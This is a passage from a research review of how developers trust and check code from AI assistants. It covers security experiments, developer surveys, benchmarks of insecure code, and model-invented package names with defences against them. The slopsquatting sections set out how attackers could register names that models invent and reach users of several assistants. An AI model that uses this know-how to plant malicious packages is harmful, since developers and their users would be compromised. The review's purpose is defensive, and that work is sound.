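People who trusted the assistant less produced safer code. In the folder task set by Perry and colleagues, assisted participants who gave secure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 1.5 on average, while those who gave insecure answers rated it at 4.0. Across all tasks, 87 per cent of secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had written. Distrust may have made people check more, or people who knew about security may have recognised the bad suggestions and trusted the assistant less as a result. If security knowledge made the difference, telling everyone to be suspicious would help very little.

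Paying for the assistant made no clear difference to trust. On a seven-point scale, users of free Gemini rated their trust in it to write secure code at 4.20 on average, and users of the paid version at 4.06. However, two participants said they trusted the paid version more because it was the premium product.

### How fair the comparisons are

Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, argue that a fair comparison between people and models should give both the same instructions and computing environment. The people's skill should suit the model they are compared with, and researchers should judge security only in code that works. Egli and Balebako tested their method on 13 exercises with five OpenAI models. For the human code, they used published solutions rather than recruiting people. All of these solutions ran without errors, and some were by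 top-ranked competitors in a programming contest. They note that solutions selected this way do not represent ordinary developers. The four experiments avoid this problem by comparing people with other people on the same task.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of task. In Egli and Balebako's trial, the exercise affected whether the code was correct more than the model did, partly because there were 13 exercises and only five models. The few security errors also clustered by exercise. Jost and colleagues set one project and Mousavi and colleagues set two tasks, so neither result is strong evidence about other kinds of programming.

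Judging only working code makes sense when comparing finished programs, but it can distort an experiment. Copilot doubled the number of people who finished the Gmail task. Some of them would presumably have failed without it, and most of their counterparts in the other group were left out of the security review because they had no working code. The review therefore compared a broad range of assisted developers with the most capable unassisted ones, which makes the assistant look worse than it is.

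Working without AI, as a control group must, is also becoming unusual for developers. Only one of the 159 developers in the Gemini experiment said they did not commonly use any AI tool, so working without AI was a change of routine for nearly all of them. Of the 47 unassisted developers whose programs worked, 34 said they would have liked AI help. Jost and colleagues excluded seven people who used AI when they were not supposed to. They could not verify that the rest had complied, and any who secretly used AI would have made the groups look more alike.

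The participants also had little to lose from a security flaw, because all four teams paid people for taking part and none paid more for secure code. A developer whose employer would suffer from a breach may check more carefully, though a busy one may check less. The samples were small as well. Jost and colleagues planned theirs to detect a medium-sized effect and acknowledge that they could have missed a smaller one.

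The assistants in these studies are also dated. Even Mousavi and colleagues, who published in 2026, tested a version of Copilot that ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer model might well choose a current encryption protocol without being prompted to. The findings about people's judgement should hold for longer, because using a better model does not make people better at recognising insecure code, although its code may contain fewer flaws for them to miss.

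### Getting people to check

The simplest remedy is to tell developers that security matters. Perry, Jost and Mousavi, each working with colleagues, all did this in some form, but most of the code was still insecure. None had a comparison group without the reminder, so their results don't show how much it helped. Even with the reminder, people rarely asked the assistant for secure code. Seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, 1 per cent of prompts mentioned security or safety.

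Two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One told it to act as a security expert, but its first reply still contained all three mistakes found in the connection task. When he asked it to double-check, it corrected the most serious mistake, which was accepting any certificate. The other developer asked for a security review and received relevant advice about storing credentials, but finished the task without acting on it.

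Mousavi and colleagues then tried a security reminder aimed at the model. They took 38 saved conversations and added a request to review the code and improve it according to security best practices. In the connection task, Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 cases where the code used an outdated protocol or didn't specify one, and the only case where the code accepted any certificate. Copilot added the missing check of the server's name in 42 per cent of cases and recommended one in nearly half of the rest. In the Gmail task, it warned about stored passwords and tokens but never mentioned the missing protections against forged requests and stolen codes.

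This experiment used security tasks but had no human participants, so it didn't measure how long developers would take to think of the request, wait for the answer, read it and decide whether to accept the changes, or how the request would affect the code they finally submit. A follow-up request would probably take only a small part of the 39 minutes that Copilot saved on the Gmail task. But people may not spend the time they save on checking, and Sandoval and colleagues saw no sign that their assisted students had used it to fix bugs. Having a model review its own code is also a weak form of verification, as the Gmail results illustrate.

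Other remedies try to change how people judge a suggestion. An assistant can make the developer attempt an answer before showing its own, explain its suggestion, show how uncertain it is, or highlight the tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces) most likely to be wrong. None of the four experiments compared people who had one of these features with people who didn't. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested explanations in maze experiments, not on a security task, and found that they helped when they made checking much easier.

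Explanations of code are harder to check than a route through a maze, and they can increase trust without improving the code. Twelve participants in the Gemini experiment said they trusted Gemini's suggestions because it explained them well. An explanation helps developers only if they can compare it with something else they know, because it comes from the same source they are supposed to be checking.

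Perry and colleagues suggest that code editors should show a library's documentation and warnings when an assistant recommends it. This would have suited the signing task, where the documentation already contained the warning. The warning would also come from the library's maintainers rather than the model. Sandoval and colleagues propose marking problematic lines as people write, but neither team tested its idea.

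The connection task offers some evidence for relying more on secure defaults and less on developers' attention. Java's standard settings check that a trusted authority has issued a server's certificate, and 41 of the 44 developers left that check in place. Given the same reminder, none of them wrote the extra code needed to check that the certificate belonged to the right server. This was not a controlled comparison, and the researchers had set up the computers so that the standard check would accept their server. Developers whose server fails the check have a reason to switch it off.

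## Surveys, interviews and usage records: how often the check is skipped

Developers in an experiment know that someone will study their code, so researchers use surveys, interviews, observation and usage records to find out how much people check in ordinary work. This evidence suggests that most developers distrust AI output to some degree, that about half say they check it every time, and that the usual check is to run the code. It does not show what share of all outputs people accept unchecked.

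### How far developers say they trust the output

*Developer Survey 2026* (2026), run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of the respondents, 14,304 answered a single-choice question about how much they trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their workflow.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
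| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The most common answer is about being able to check, which doesn't mean people do. A developer may feel comfortable with a generated function because they could read it, and then not read it. The answer also leaves out things that are hard to verify. Few people can quickly tell whether a package's publisher is honest, though most can see whether a chart looks right.

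Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express any trust to get 87 per cent, and compares this with 31 per cent in 2025. The two figures probably measure different things. The 2025 question was about the accuracy of AI output, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) put the share who trusted it at 33 per cent, down from 43 per cent a year earlier. Someone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks counts towards the 87 per cent but could easily have said in 2025 that they didn't trust its accuracy, so the comparison is poor evidence that trust has nearly tripled.

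The respondents were volunteers. According to Libnanews' *Developers*, Stack Overflow recruited them between 23 June and 5 August through channels including its website, blog and mailing list. Our World in Data warns that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Programmers who still visit a site where people answer questions may also be more inclined than others to check a model's output.

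### How often they say they check

SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code quality, asked about checking more directly in a survey of more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. As @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports, 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent said they always checked it before committing it, which means saving it to the project's history. (This 48 per cent has nothing to do with the similar figure in the Stack Overflow table, which came from different people answering a different question.)

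A company that sells code checking benefits from a wide gap between distrust and checking, so the result needs independent confirmation. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show how often the other 52 per cent skip the check, which could be one time in a hundred or almost every time. Developers can reasonably leave some code they distrust unchecked, because checking a throwaway script may take more time than an error in it would waste. However, 58 per cent of the developers used AI on mission-critical services, where skipping the check is harder to justify. The published figures don't show whether the people who skip checks do so on that work.

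Other survey results measure checking only indirectly. Stack Overflow asked how important it is for AI answers to cite their sources, and 93 per cent of 13,945 respondents considered it at least somewhat important. This shows that people want to be able to check, but not that they open the sources. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 16 per cent said they visited the site more often to check where an AI answer came from, a smaller share than the year before. Some of the rest may check elsewhere.

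Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports a smaller survey about learning, in which only 1 per cent of respondents used AI alone and 58 per cent used both AI and technical documentation. People can use documentation to catch a model's mistakes, but they also read it for other reasons.

The surveys give more detail on where developers limit their use of AI. When developing with AI, 67 per cent use it to generate code in areas they know well, where output is easier to check, and 20 per cent use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot production systems, which users depend on. AI-written code can still reach users through production systems that people operate themselves, so the 20 per cent figure doesn't measure how often AI output reaches them.

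### What people do on a particular task

People report less checking when asked about one recent task than when asked about their general habits. O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers who write code about one recent task, and analysed 506 usable written accounts from July and August 2025. Almost all came from the United States, and most from universities. Running the code was the most common check. Only 19.4 per cent described reading the code, and 8.9 per cent consulting documentation or another reference. About half mentioned only one kind of check.

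Of the same 506 people, 28.7 per cent said they regularly used unit tests (small automatic tests of individual parts of a program) and 33.6 per cent said they regularly used code review. Yet very few mentioned automated tests or another person's review when describing a specific AI-assisted task. Part of the gap is reasonable, since a small task such as changing the colours on a chart doesn't need a test suite. O'Brien and colleagues also counted only what respondents explicitly wrote, so someone who mentioned looking at a chart was not counted as having run the code that drew it.

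The researchers adapted their checks to the work to some extent. Of the 59 who described mathematical or scientific computing, only 7 relied solely on running the code. Others compared the results with published values or worked through the mathematics themselves. In debugging, 31 of 88 mentioned only running the code, usually to see whether the original error had gone. That confirms the repair but doesn't test much of what else the new code does. One respondent admitted that the longer they worked on a piece of code and the more complicated it got, "the less I read it". If others do the same, researchers check their code less as it becomes more complicated and needs more checking.

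In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) could compare what people said with what they did, whereas O'Brien and colleagues relied on people's memories. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. The engineers could choose between writing a function that updates a user's profile, starting a new server project, and repairing an upload function that mixed up different users' files. The instructions did not mention security.

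In the interviews, most engineers rated their trust in AI at between 4 and 7 out of 10, and several described catching vulnerabilities in its code. Yet according to most of the paper, none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, though one passage implies that two did. Only two found a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that the profile code took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could edit someone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and its reply included attacks that overwhelm a server with traffic, which he had not considered. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

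Bappy and colleagues conclude that assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. A developer who writes the profile function by hand has to decide how the program identifies the user. When an assistant writes it, that decision is already in the code, and the developer has to notice it. The explanation is convincing, but the evidence for a change over time is weaker, because the researchers did not watch anyone work without an assistant and relied on engineers' descriptions of how they used to work. In the controlled experiments, developers without an assistant also missed many flaws.

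Two out of 14 is also not an estimate of how often developers in general catch such problems. Bappy and colleagues recruited the engineers through professional contacts, and none had more than five years' experience. The stakes were also low. One engineer was satisfied with the result for a research session but said it wouldn't satisfy him in his job. But the engineers had all just spent part of the session discussing security, which should have made them more careful than usual.

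The mismatch between what engineers said and what they did is more useful for interpreting surveys. Some described AI as a junior colleague whose work they had to review, but they did not consistently ask it for secure code. Developers know they ought to check, so SonarSource's 48 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low.

Experience seems to affect how developers rate AI against themselves more than how they check its output. O'Brien and colleagues found that people with less than about four years of programming tended to rate the tool as better at the task than they were, while more experienced people tended to rate themselves as better. Yet the checks they reported hardly varied with experience. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) describes a survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Of those with one or two years' experience, 60 per cent thought AI's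 solutions were better than their own, compared with 47 per cent of those with at least 16 years. A firm therefore can't assume that senior developers check AI output more thoroughly just because they are less impressed by it.

### How review changes as generated code grows

Assistants produce code faster than people can read it. In the JetBrains survey, 58 per cent of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing AI-generated work, and 42 per cent said they had to spend more time correcting or rewriting it. Review time per line can still fall if the amount of code grows faster than review time does. For example, if a team's output rises from 1,000 to 3,000 lines a week and its review time rises from 10 hours to 20, each 1,000 lines gets less than seven hours of review instead of ten.

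DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, describes the same pressure. Its 2025 report found that 90 per cent of technology professionals used AI at work, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026). A later DORA report on the returns from AI lists extra review time as one of three reasons why productivity often falls at first. In the same report, DORA warns that testing and approval become bottlenecks when individual developers produce code much faster. Based on about 5,000 responses, DORA advises keeping changes small because large blocks of generated code are hard to review and test, according to @IT's *AI支援開発で「伸びるチーム」「崩れるチーム」を分ける7つの能力、Googleが分析* (2026).

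Records from development tools can show delays without relying on anyone's memory. Opsera (2026), which sells software for managing development, analysed data from more than 250,000 developers and found that AI-generated pull requests waited 4.6 times as long for review as those written by people. A pull request is a change submitted for others to examine before it joins the shared code. Opsera also reports that developers using AI reached this stage 48 to 58 per cent faster on average, so some of the time they saved may have gone into waiting.

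Opsera attributes the wait to a lack of trust. Reviewers may put off code they distrust, but they may also have too many requests to handle, or the AI-generated requests may be larger. The figure comes from a press release by a company that sells a remedy, and it measures how long a request waits, not how carefully anyone reviews it.

AI agents now do some code review. According to Libnanews, Uber said in August 2026 that it attributed more than 70 per cent of its change requests to agents, and its agents also review code and investigate failed tests. Changes vary in size, so agents don't necessarily write 70 per cent of the code. People at Uber still approve some of the work or take it over. But a record that a change passed review doesn't by itself show that a person read it, and a reviewing model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

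### What an approval record can show

Many coding agents ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file, and users can often switch these requests off. Logs of the answers record what users did, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether they checked the requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who reads every request and refuses only the harmful ones approves 99.9 per cent, almost the same rate as a user who approves everything without reading.

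A record that someone turned off approval requests is clearer, since it shows that nobody approved each action in advance. It still doesn't show how much risk they took, because that depends on what the agent could access.

Some users restrict agents instead of approving every request. One engineer interviewed by Bappy and colleagues took away his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made unwanted changes. Another preferred to review proposed changes one at a time, and was alarmed to realise during the coding session that the agent could run scripts on his computer. These engineers worked out their precautions without guidance from their employers. Interviews with 15 people can't show how common such precautions are.

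To find out whether users read the requests, a firm could occasionally insert a harmless test request that a careful reader would refuse, and count how many people approve it. It could also measure response times. A user who approves a long command within half a second almost certainly hasn't read it, though one who takes longer may only have been away from the screen.

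## Tests of model output: insecure code and names that do not exist

The harm from skipping a check depends on how often the output is bad. To estimate that rate, researchers give models thousands of prompts and examine the answers. Because no developer is involved, these tests don't show which answers people would accept. They have covered insecure code, references to unsafe or outdated components, and package names that a model made up.

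### Code that works and code that is secure

A coding benchmark gives a model programming tasks and runs its answers against tests. HumanEval, a common one, scores only whether the code does what the task asked. A login function that accepts only correct passwords can pass such tests even if it stores the passwords as plain text.

A security benchmark needs further tests. Some attack the finished program, for example by typing a database command into a name field. Others use a static analyser, a program that searches code for dangerous patterns without running it. A successful attack proves that a weakness is real, but a failed one shows only that the program resisted that attack. An analyser can look for many more kinds of weakness but raises false alarms.

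The results for function and security are most useful together. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, 70 of its programs work, and 40 of those also withstand the attacks. The other 30 working programs, or 43 per cent of the 70, are insecure, but a developer who checks code only by running it would keep them. A benchmark that counted only programs without a weakness could also give credit for some of the 30 programs that don't work, since a program that does nothing is hard to attack.

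The best-known early test is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), in which Pearce and colleagues examined GitHub Copilot. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) reports that study's most famous result, that about 40 per cent of the code contained a weakness from the Top 25 list kept by MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues software flaws. Pearce and colleagues chose situations in which those weaknesses easily arise, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary programming. It is also weak evidence about current models, because the one tested dates from 2021.

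A newer experiment illustrates how a low count of flaws can mislead. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) had eight small open models write programs in four languages and searched the results with Semgrep, a static analyser. Three methods of steering the model's choice of words left almost none of the bad coding patterns that Semgrep looks for. But steering methods also produced more programs with syntax errors, and with one of the three, 29 per cent of one model's Rust programs could not run. Some of the flaws may have disappeared only because there was less usable code to search. The patterns were also signs of poor coding in general, not all of which matter for security.

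### Real components that are unsafe or out of date

Well-written code can still be insecure because of what it loads. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, turned questions from Stack Overflow into 439,138 prompts and gave them to four GPT and Llama models. They found all eleven of the supply-chain threats they looked for, which covered both ordinary code and configuration files for continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds and tests a project whenever someone changes it.

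The models often recommended components with known vulnerabilities, some of them severe. These components are real and their publishers may be honest, so looking up their names won't reveal the problem, and the program will probably pass its tests. A model learns from old code which components people use, and its training data can't include flaws discovered after training ended. Checking each component and its version against a database of known vulnerabilities can reveal these flaws.

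Other recommendations were out of date in ways an attacker could exploit. Some components had moved, and their old addresses forwarded requests to the new ones. If an attacker takes over an old address, every program that still uses it will load whatever the attacker puts there.

Li and Gao got the worst results for CI plugins. Most of the plugins named in the model output did not exist. Even a real plugin can be risky, because a developer usually selects a version by a label that the plugin's owner can move to different code. The project can then fetch different code without any change to its configuration file.

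The models also invented more components when asked to recommend some than when asked to write code. A developer may therefore need to check a library the model recommends more carefully than an import in code the model wrote. The four models are now old, so their results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it still does.

### Why a model invents a plausible name

A model writes a package name in small pieces, choosing each one largely by how likely it is to come next. Unless it has a search tool, it doesn't look the name up. Real package names follow conventions, so likely pieces can easily combine into a name that sounds right but that nobody has used. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrote a program that loaded two packages for monitoring software, `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node` and `@opentelemetry/auto`.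 The second does not exist. This mistake is harmless because only the owner of the `@opentelemetry` prefix can publish under it, but most invented names have no such protection.

In Python, the name used to load a package can differ from the name used to install it. For example, developers load Google's Protocol Buffers as `google.protobuf`, but a model that suggests installing `google-protobuf` is wrong. Churilov suspects that tutorials and forum posts spread such errors by using informal names, and that models from different companies then learn the same ones. Models also mix up languages. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7 per cent of the Python package names invented by the models they tested were real JavaScript packages.

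Misspelling explains much less, since only 13.4 per cent of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one and almost half differed by six or more. An attacker who registers misspellings of popular packages, an older trick called typosquatting, would therefore miss most of the invented names and would have to query a model to find them.

This works because models repeat many of the names they invent. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had each produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times on the same model. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43 per cent of the prompts, in none for 39 per cent, and in some for the remaining 18 per cent. The study tested four models writing Python, and because it reran only prompts that had already produced an invented name, these percentages do not measure how often models invent names.

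The pattern suggests that some invented names appear by chance, because a model picks its next piece of text partly at random, while others recur because they are the model's most likely answer. Increasing the randomness produced more invented names, and at the highest settings open models produced more invented names than correct ones. Preventing the models from choosing unlikely pieces of text did not help, presumably because a recurring wrong name is made of likely ones.

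### How often it happens

Spracklen and colleagues ran their main test on 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Half the prompts came from questions on Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The 576,000 code samples yielded 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7 per cent were missing from the registries. The average share of missing names was 5.2 per cent for commercial models, all of them from OpenAI, and 21.7 per cent for open models.

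Later studies counted in different ways, so their figures are not all comparable.

| Study | Models | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | 16 models from 2023–24 | Share of package names that do not exist | 5.2% (commercial), 21.7% (open) |
| *Importing Phantoms* | 11 models, mostly open, from 2024 | Share of prompts that produced at least one invented name | 0.2% to 46.2%, depending on model and language |
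| Churilov | 5 large providers' models, tested in April 2026 | Share of package names that do not exist | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Churilov | The same 5 models | Share of answers with at least one invented name | 2.2% to 3.4% |
| Djire and colleagues | 8 small open models, tested in 2026 | Share of package names that do not exist | 16.1% to 47.9% |

Churilov gave the old prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek, the only open model, did about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 had closed for models at this level. None of the five beat the best model tested in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 3.59 per cent. The old prompts were public and may have been in the newer models' training data, which would make the newer models' measured rates too low.

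The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the packages it named, but the lowest share of answers containing an invented name, because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts. A firm that used the second measure to choose a model would partly be favoring it for failing to give usable code.

The results also depend on how researchers extract the names. Only 7 per cent of the output that Spracklen and colleagues collected contained an install command, so they asked each model which packages its code or the original task required. A developer might do something similar after an error message, but most of the names were therefore answers to a follow-up question. Churilov took names from the install commands and import lines in the code itself, so his comparison with 2024 is rough.

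This difference may explain why Spracklen and colleagues found more invented names in JavaScript than in Python, while Churilov found more in Python for every model. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned JavaScript's naming conventions better. But Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, also read the imports in the code, and the 2024 models they tested already invented names less often in JavaScript on average, so the reversal may not come from any change in the models.

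Researchers can also mistake real names for invented ones. The modules in Python's standard library come with the language and need no installation, so they do not appear in the registry. Djire and colleagues found that counting these modules as inventions raised the apparent rate for Python from 24.7 to 32.3 per cent under normal settings. Churilov found no such error in his data, but earlier versions of his paper counted correct import names as invented packages when they differed from the names used for installation. Correcting this and checking every name twice against the live registries lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

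Small models invent names much more often than large ones. Some firms run small models on their own computers to keep their code private from the provider, which exposes their developers to more invented names. Krishna and colleagues also found that models specialised for coding invented names about twice as often as general models, but most of the specialised models were small, so size may explain much of the difference.

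Churilov tested models that answer from memory, not agents that can search a package registry. Such an agent should recommend nonexistent packages less often, because it can look up a package first and can learn from a failed installation that the name was wrong. If an attacker has registered the name, however, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no such warning.

### From an invented name to a malicious package

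Seth Larson, a developer at the Python Software Foundation, coined the word slopsquatting for attacks that use these names, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The attack needs few resources, since anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or on npm, its JavaScript equivalent, and neither reviews a new user's first upload. Churilov's survey of five models cost about $1,160, and an attacker interested in one subject could spend far less.

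Models from several companies can invent the same package name, so an attacker who registers it could reach customers of all of them. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. Such overlap is unusual. In the 2024 tests, 81 per cent of the distinct invented names came from only one model. The 104 shared names are still attractive to an attacker who doesn't know which assistant a victim uses.

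Researchers have shown that developers will install such packages. In the best-known demonstration, a researcher named Lanyado published a harmless package under an invented name, huggingface-cli. Spracklen and colleagues report that people downloaded it and other projects came to depend on it. They decided against running a similar trial themselves because they thought it would mislead people and harm the registry.

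Defenders also register package names to keep them from attackers, so a registered name is not proof of an attack. Krishna and colleagues describe a harmless Ruby package, arangodb, that an engineer published to block squatters. Its description warns readers that they may have installed it without checking whether the code ChatGPT wrote referred to a real package.

Churilov found that of 2,282 names that did not exist when a model produced them, 25 (1.1 per cent) had appeared on a registry about six months later. One contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and the other 22 contained files that Churilov did not open, so he can't say how many were malicious. The malware does not prove that its publisher got the name from a model, or that a model led anyone to install the package.

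These counts allow a rough estimate of the danger if we assume that 4.5 per cent of the package names a model suggests are invented, and that every invented name comes up equally often. If the one package with known malware was the only dangerous one, about 1 in 51,000 suggestions would have led to malware while it was online. If the 22 unopened packages were malicious too, the figure would be about 1 in 2,200. In the earlier example, a $5 check was worth making once the chance of malware exceeded 1 in 8,000, so here it is worth making only if enough of the unopened packages were malicious. Assuming an equal spread also understates the danger, because an attacker would choose names that come up often.

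Models also suggest the names of malicious packages that registries have already removed. Churilov's data include at least 23 such names. A model might have learned such a name from real code or from discussion of the package rather than invented it. Either way, a developer who follows the suggestion faces the same risk if somebody manages to publish under that name again.

Churilov accidentally tested whether publishing a list of invented package names helps attackers. He sent his list of names shared by all five models to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company, and the next day he mistakenly put it online, where it stayed for six months. In his main comparison, nobody registered any of 87 published names, while someone registered 2 of 101 similar unpublished names. This is weak evidence that publication is safe, because the comparison could only have detected a rise in the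 registration rate from about 1 per cent to more than 10 per cent. Attackers who can easily make their own lists may have little use for a published one.

### Invented web addresses and accounts

The models that Li and Gao tested also invented web domains and GitHub accounts. Anyone can buy an unregistered domain or open an account under an unused name, so the attack is the same as with packages. But the victim does not always have to install anything, because a web page can load a script directly from an address on every visit. Whoever controls that address can change the script at any time. The developer may have tested the page when the address led nowhere and then forgotten about it.

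People who never write code face a similar problem when they ask a chatbot for a company's website. If the chatbot gives an address that the company doesn't own, an attacker can buy it and put up a copy of the company's login page. The padlock in the browser shows only that the connection is encrypted, so it doesn't protect visitors from a fake site. They can check the address against another source, such as a bank card or an old statement.

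### Getting models to invent fewer names

Spracklen and colleagues tried three defences on two open models. Retrieval searches a database for suitable packages and adds their names to the prompt. In self-checking, the model labels each package it named as real or invented, and generates a new answer if it labels any as invented. Fine-tuning trains the model further on answers without invented names. The table gives the share of invented names with each defence.

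| Defence | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama because it classified most packages as real, including the ones it had made up. Fine-tuning worked best. It led DeepSeek Coder to recommend far fewer nonexistent packages, but it also cut the share of HumanEval problems the model solved from 51.4 to 25.3 per cent.

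Later methods try to make smaller changes to the model. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes a form of unlearning that repeatedly searches for prompts that trigger invented names and trains the model not to produce those names. It reduced the rate of invented names by 88 per cent without lowering scores on coding benchmarks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, find the parts of a model that most affect its preference for invented names and adjust only those. The changes fit in a file smaller than a megabyte.

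The editing method's measured effect depended heavily on the task tested. It cut the rate of invented packages by 79.9 per cent on the prompts used for editing and by 65.4 per cent on new requests for package recommendations, but by only 12.8 per cent when the models had to write code. A developer who asks for a program and installs whatever it imports would therefore see little benefit.

Restricting what the model can write gives a stronger result. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that a registry's list of packages is finite, so a program can always check whether a name is on it. Once the model begins an install command, PackMonitor blocks any text that could not lead to a listed name, and it lets the name end only where a listed name ends. In tests with five models, this reduced the rate of nonexistent package names to zero and added between 0.05 and 0.3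 seconds to each answer.

The design guarantees only that install commands will not contain invented package names, provided that the list is up to date and the program recognises the command. The model's code can still import a package that doesn't exist, and a developer who sees the resulting error may type the install command by hand. When the method blocks an invented name, the model has to complete it as a name on the list, and that package may have nothing to do with the task. The method also requires control over how the model generates text, which customers of a hosted model often lack.

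Djire and colleagues compared seven defences that leave the model unchanged, using eight small models and four languages. Without a defence, the models invented 29.7 per cent of the names on average. Retrieval did best, at 18.1 per cent, and gave the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language. But it raised the rate in JavaScript for seven of the eight models, and by 12.7 percentage points on average across all eight. The researchers suspect that the database or the way they searched it caused the increase. A firm can't assume that retrieval will help without testing it on the languages it uses.

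Self-checking and always choosing the most likely next piece of text each brought the average down to 25.6 per cent. The second only requires changing a setting, so it takes almost no effort to try. Djire and colleagues also measured whether the recommended packages suited the task, since a model could avoid inventing names by recommending nothing. Choosing the most likely text did best on that measure.

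The defences worked less well when the prompt itself contained a fake name. Djire and colleagues told the models to install and use packages that did not exist, as a user might after reading a bad tutorial. The rate of invented names for Mistral 7B, which had done best under normal conditions, rose from 8–25 per cent to 47–77 per cent, depending on the language. Retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations. Methods that only steer the choice of words did poorly, since a name in the prompt makes the same name more likely in the answer and these methods have nothing to check it against. These rates are not directly comparable with the normal ones, because in this test a model that obeyed the user counted as having invented a name.

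### When the name exists because an attacker registered it

An attacker who registers an invented name defeats a registry lookup and the other defences that use the registry to decide which names are real. PackMonitor allows the name once someone updates its list from the registry. Churilov notes that the unlearning method in *LLM Ghostbusters* also uses the registry to separate real names from invented ones, so a name that an attacker has already registered would count as a good answer during training.

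A registry lookup saves developers from failed installations by catching names that nobody has registered, but those are the harmless cases. The wrong names that still reach a firm's developers are registered, and developers who know about the lookup may be less suspicious of them. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names that small local models produced were already on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes. Many of these may be harmless, but a lookup would accept them all.

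Allow-lists avoid this weakness because developers can install only packages their firm has approved, which excludes an attacker's new package. The list can also supply the names for PackMonitor, which then protects against registered names as well as unregistered ones. Spracklen and colleagues consider a curated list more effective than a full registry but call it blunt, since someone has to keep it up to date. Keeping it current takes the most work for unusual tasks, where models may also be more likely to invent names. If approval takes a week, developers will look for ways around the list.

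Checking a package's popularity takes less work than approving each package individually. Spracklen and colleagues built their retrieval database from the 20,000 most popular Python packages, so a newly registered package would not have been in it. The database only made valid names more likely, since the model could still name packages from memory. A firm that allows only popular packages will block many useful ones with few users, and attackers can download their own packages to inflate the download count.

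With a waiting period, an installer refuses anything published in, say, the last two weeks, which gives registries and security companies time to find malware before it reaches the firm. This works best against an attacker who takes over a popular package and adds malware, because many users will download the new version and one of them may soon notice. A slopsquatter can wait longer, because few people install an obscure package in its first two weeks and a model may keep suggesting the name for as long as the model is in use. The rule must apply to each new version, not only to new names, or an attacker can publish something harmless, wait, and add the malware later.

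Comparing a package's registration date with the model's training cutoff is a more precise check for names the model produces from memory. Krishna and colleagues count a package as invented if it was first registered after that cutoff, even if it exists by the time of the test. The model could not have learned of such a package in training, so a matching name is suspicious. The rule would catch an attacker who registers a name after seeing a current model invent it, however long the attacker waits. It misses malicious packages registered before the cutoff, and it raises false alarms when an assistant legitimately finds a new package by searching the web.

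Registries can protect even developers who make no checks. When Churilov disclosed more than 100 invented Python names, PyPI's security team told him that outsiders could register only 41 of them. PyPI already prohibited the others or treated them as spellings of existing names. npm had replaced 13 malicious packages in his data with placeholders, so a developer who installs one at a model's suggestion gets a package that does nothing. Blocking the names that several models invent would take far less work than having every developer check for them, but registries would have to keep adding names as new models invent more.

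## Scans of public hubs: model files, plugins and agent skills

Researchers and security companies run automatic scans over thousands of files to find out how many of the models and plugins on public hubs are harmful. A scan covers far more files than people could read, but its count of harmful files depends on what the scanner treats as malicious and how often it is wrong.

### Model files that run code when they load

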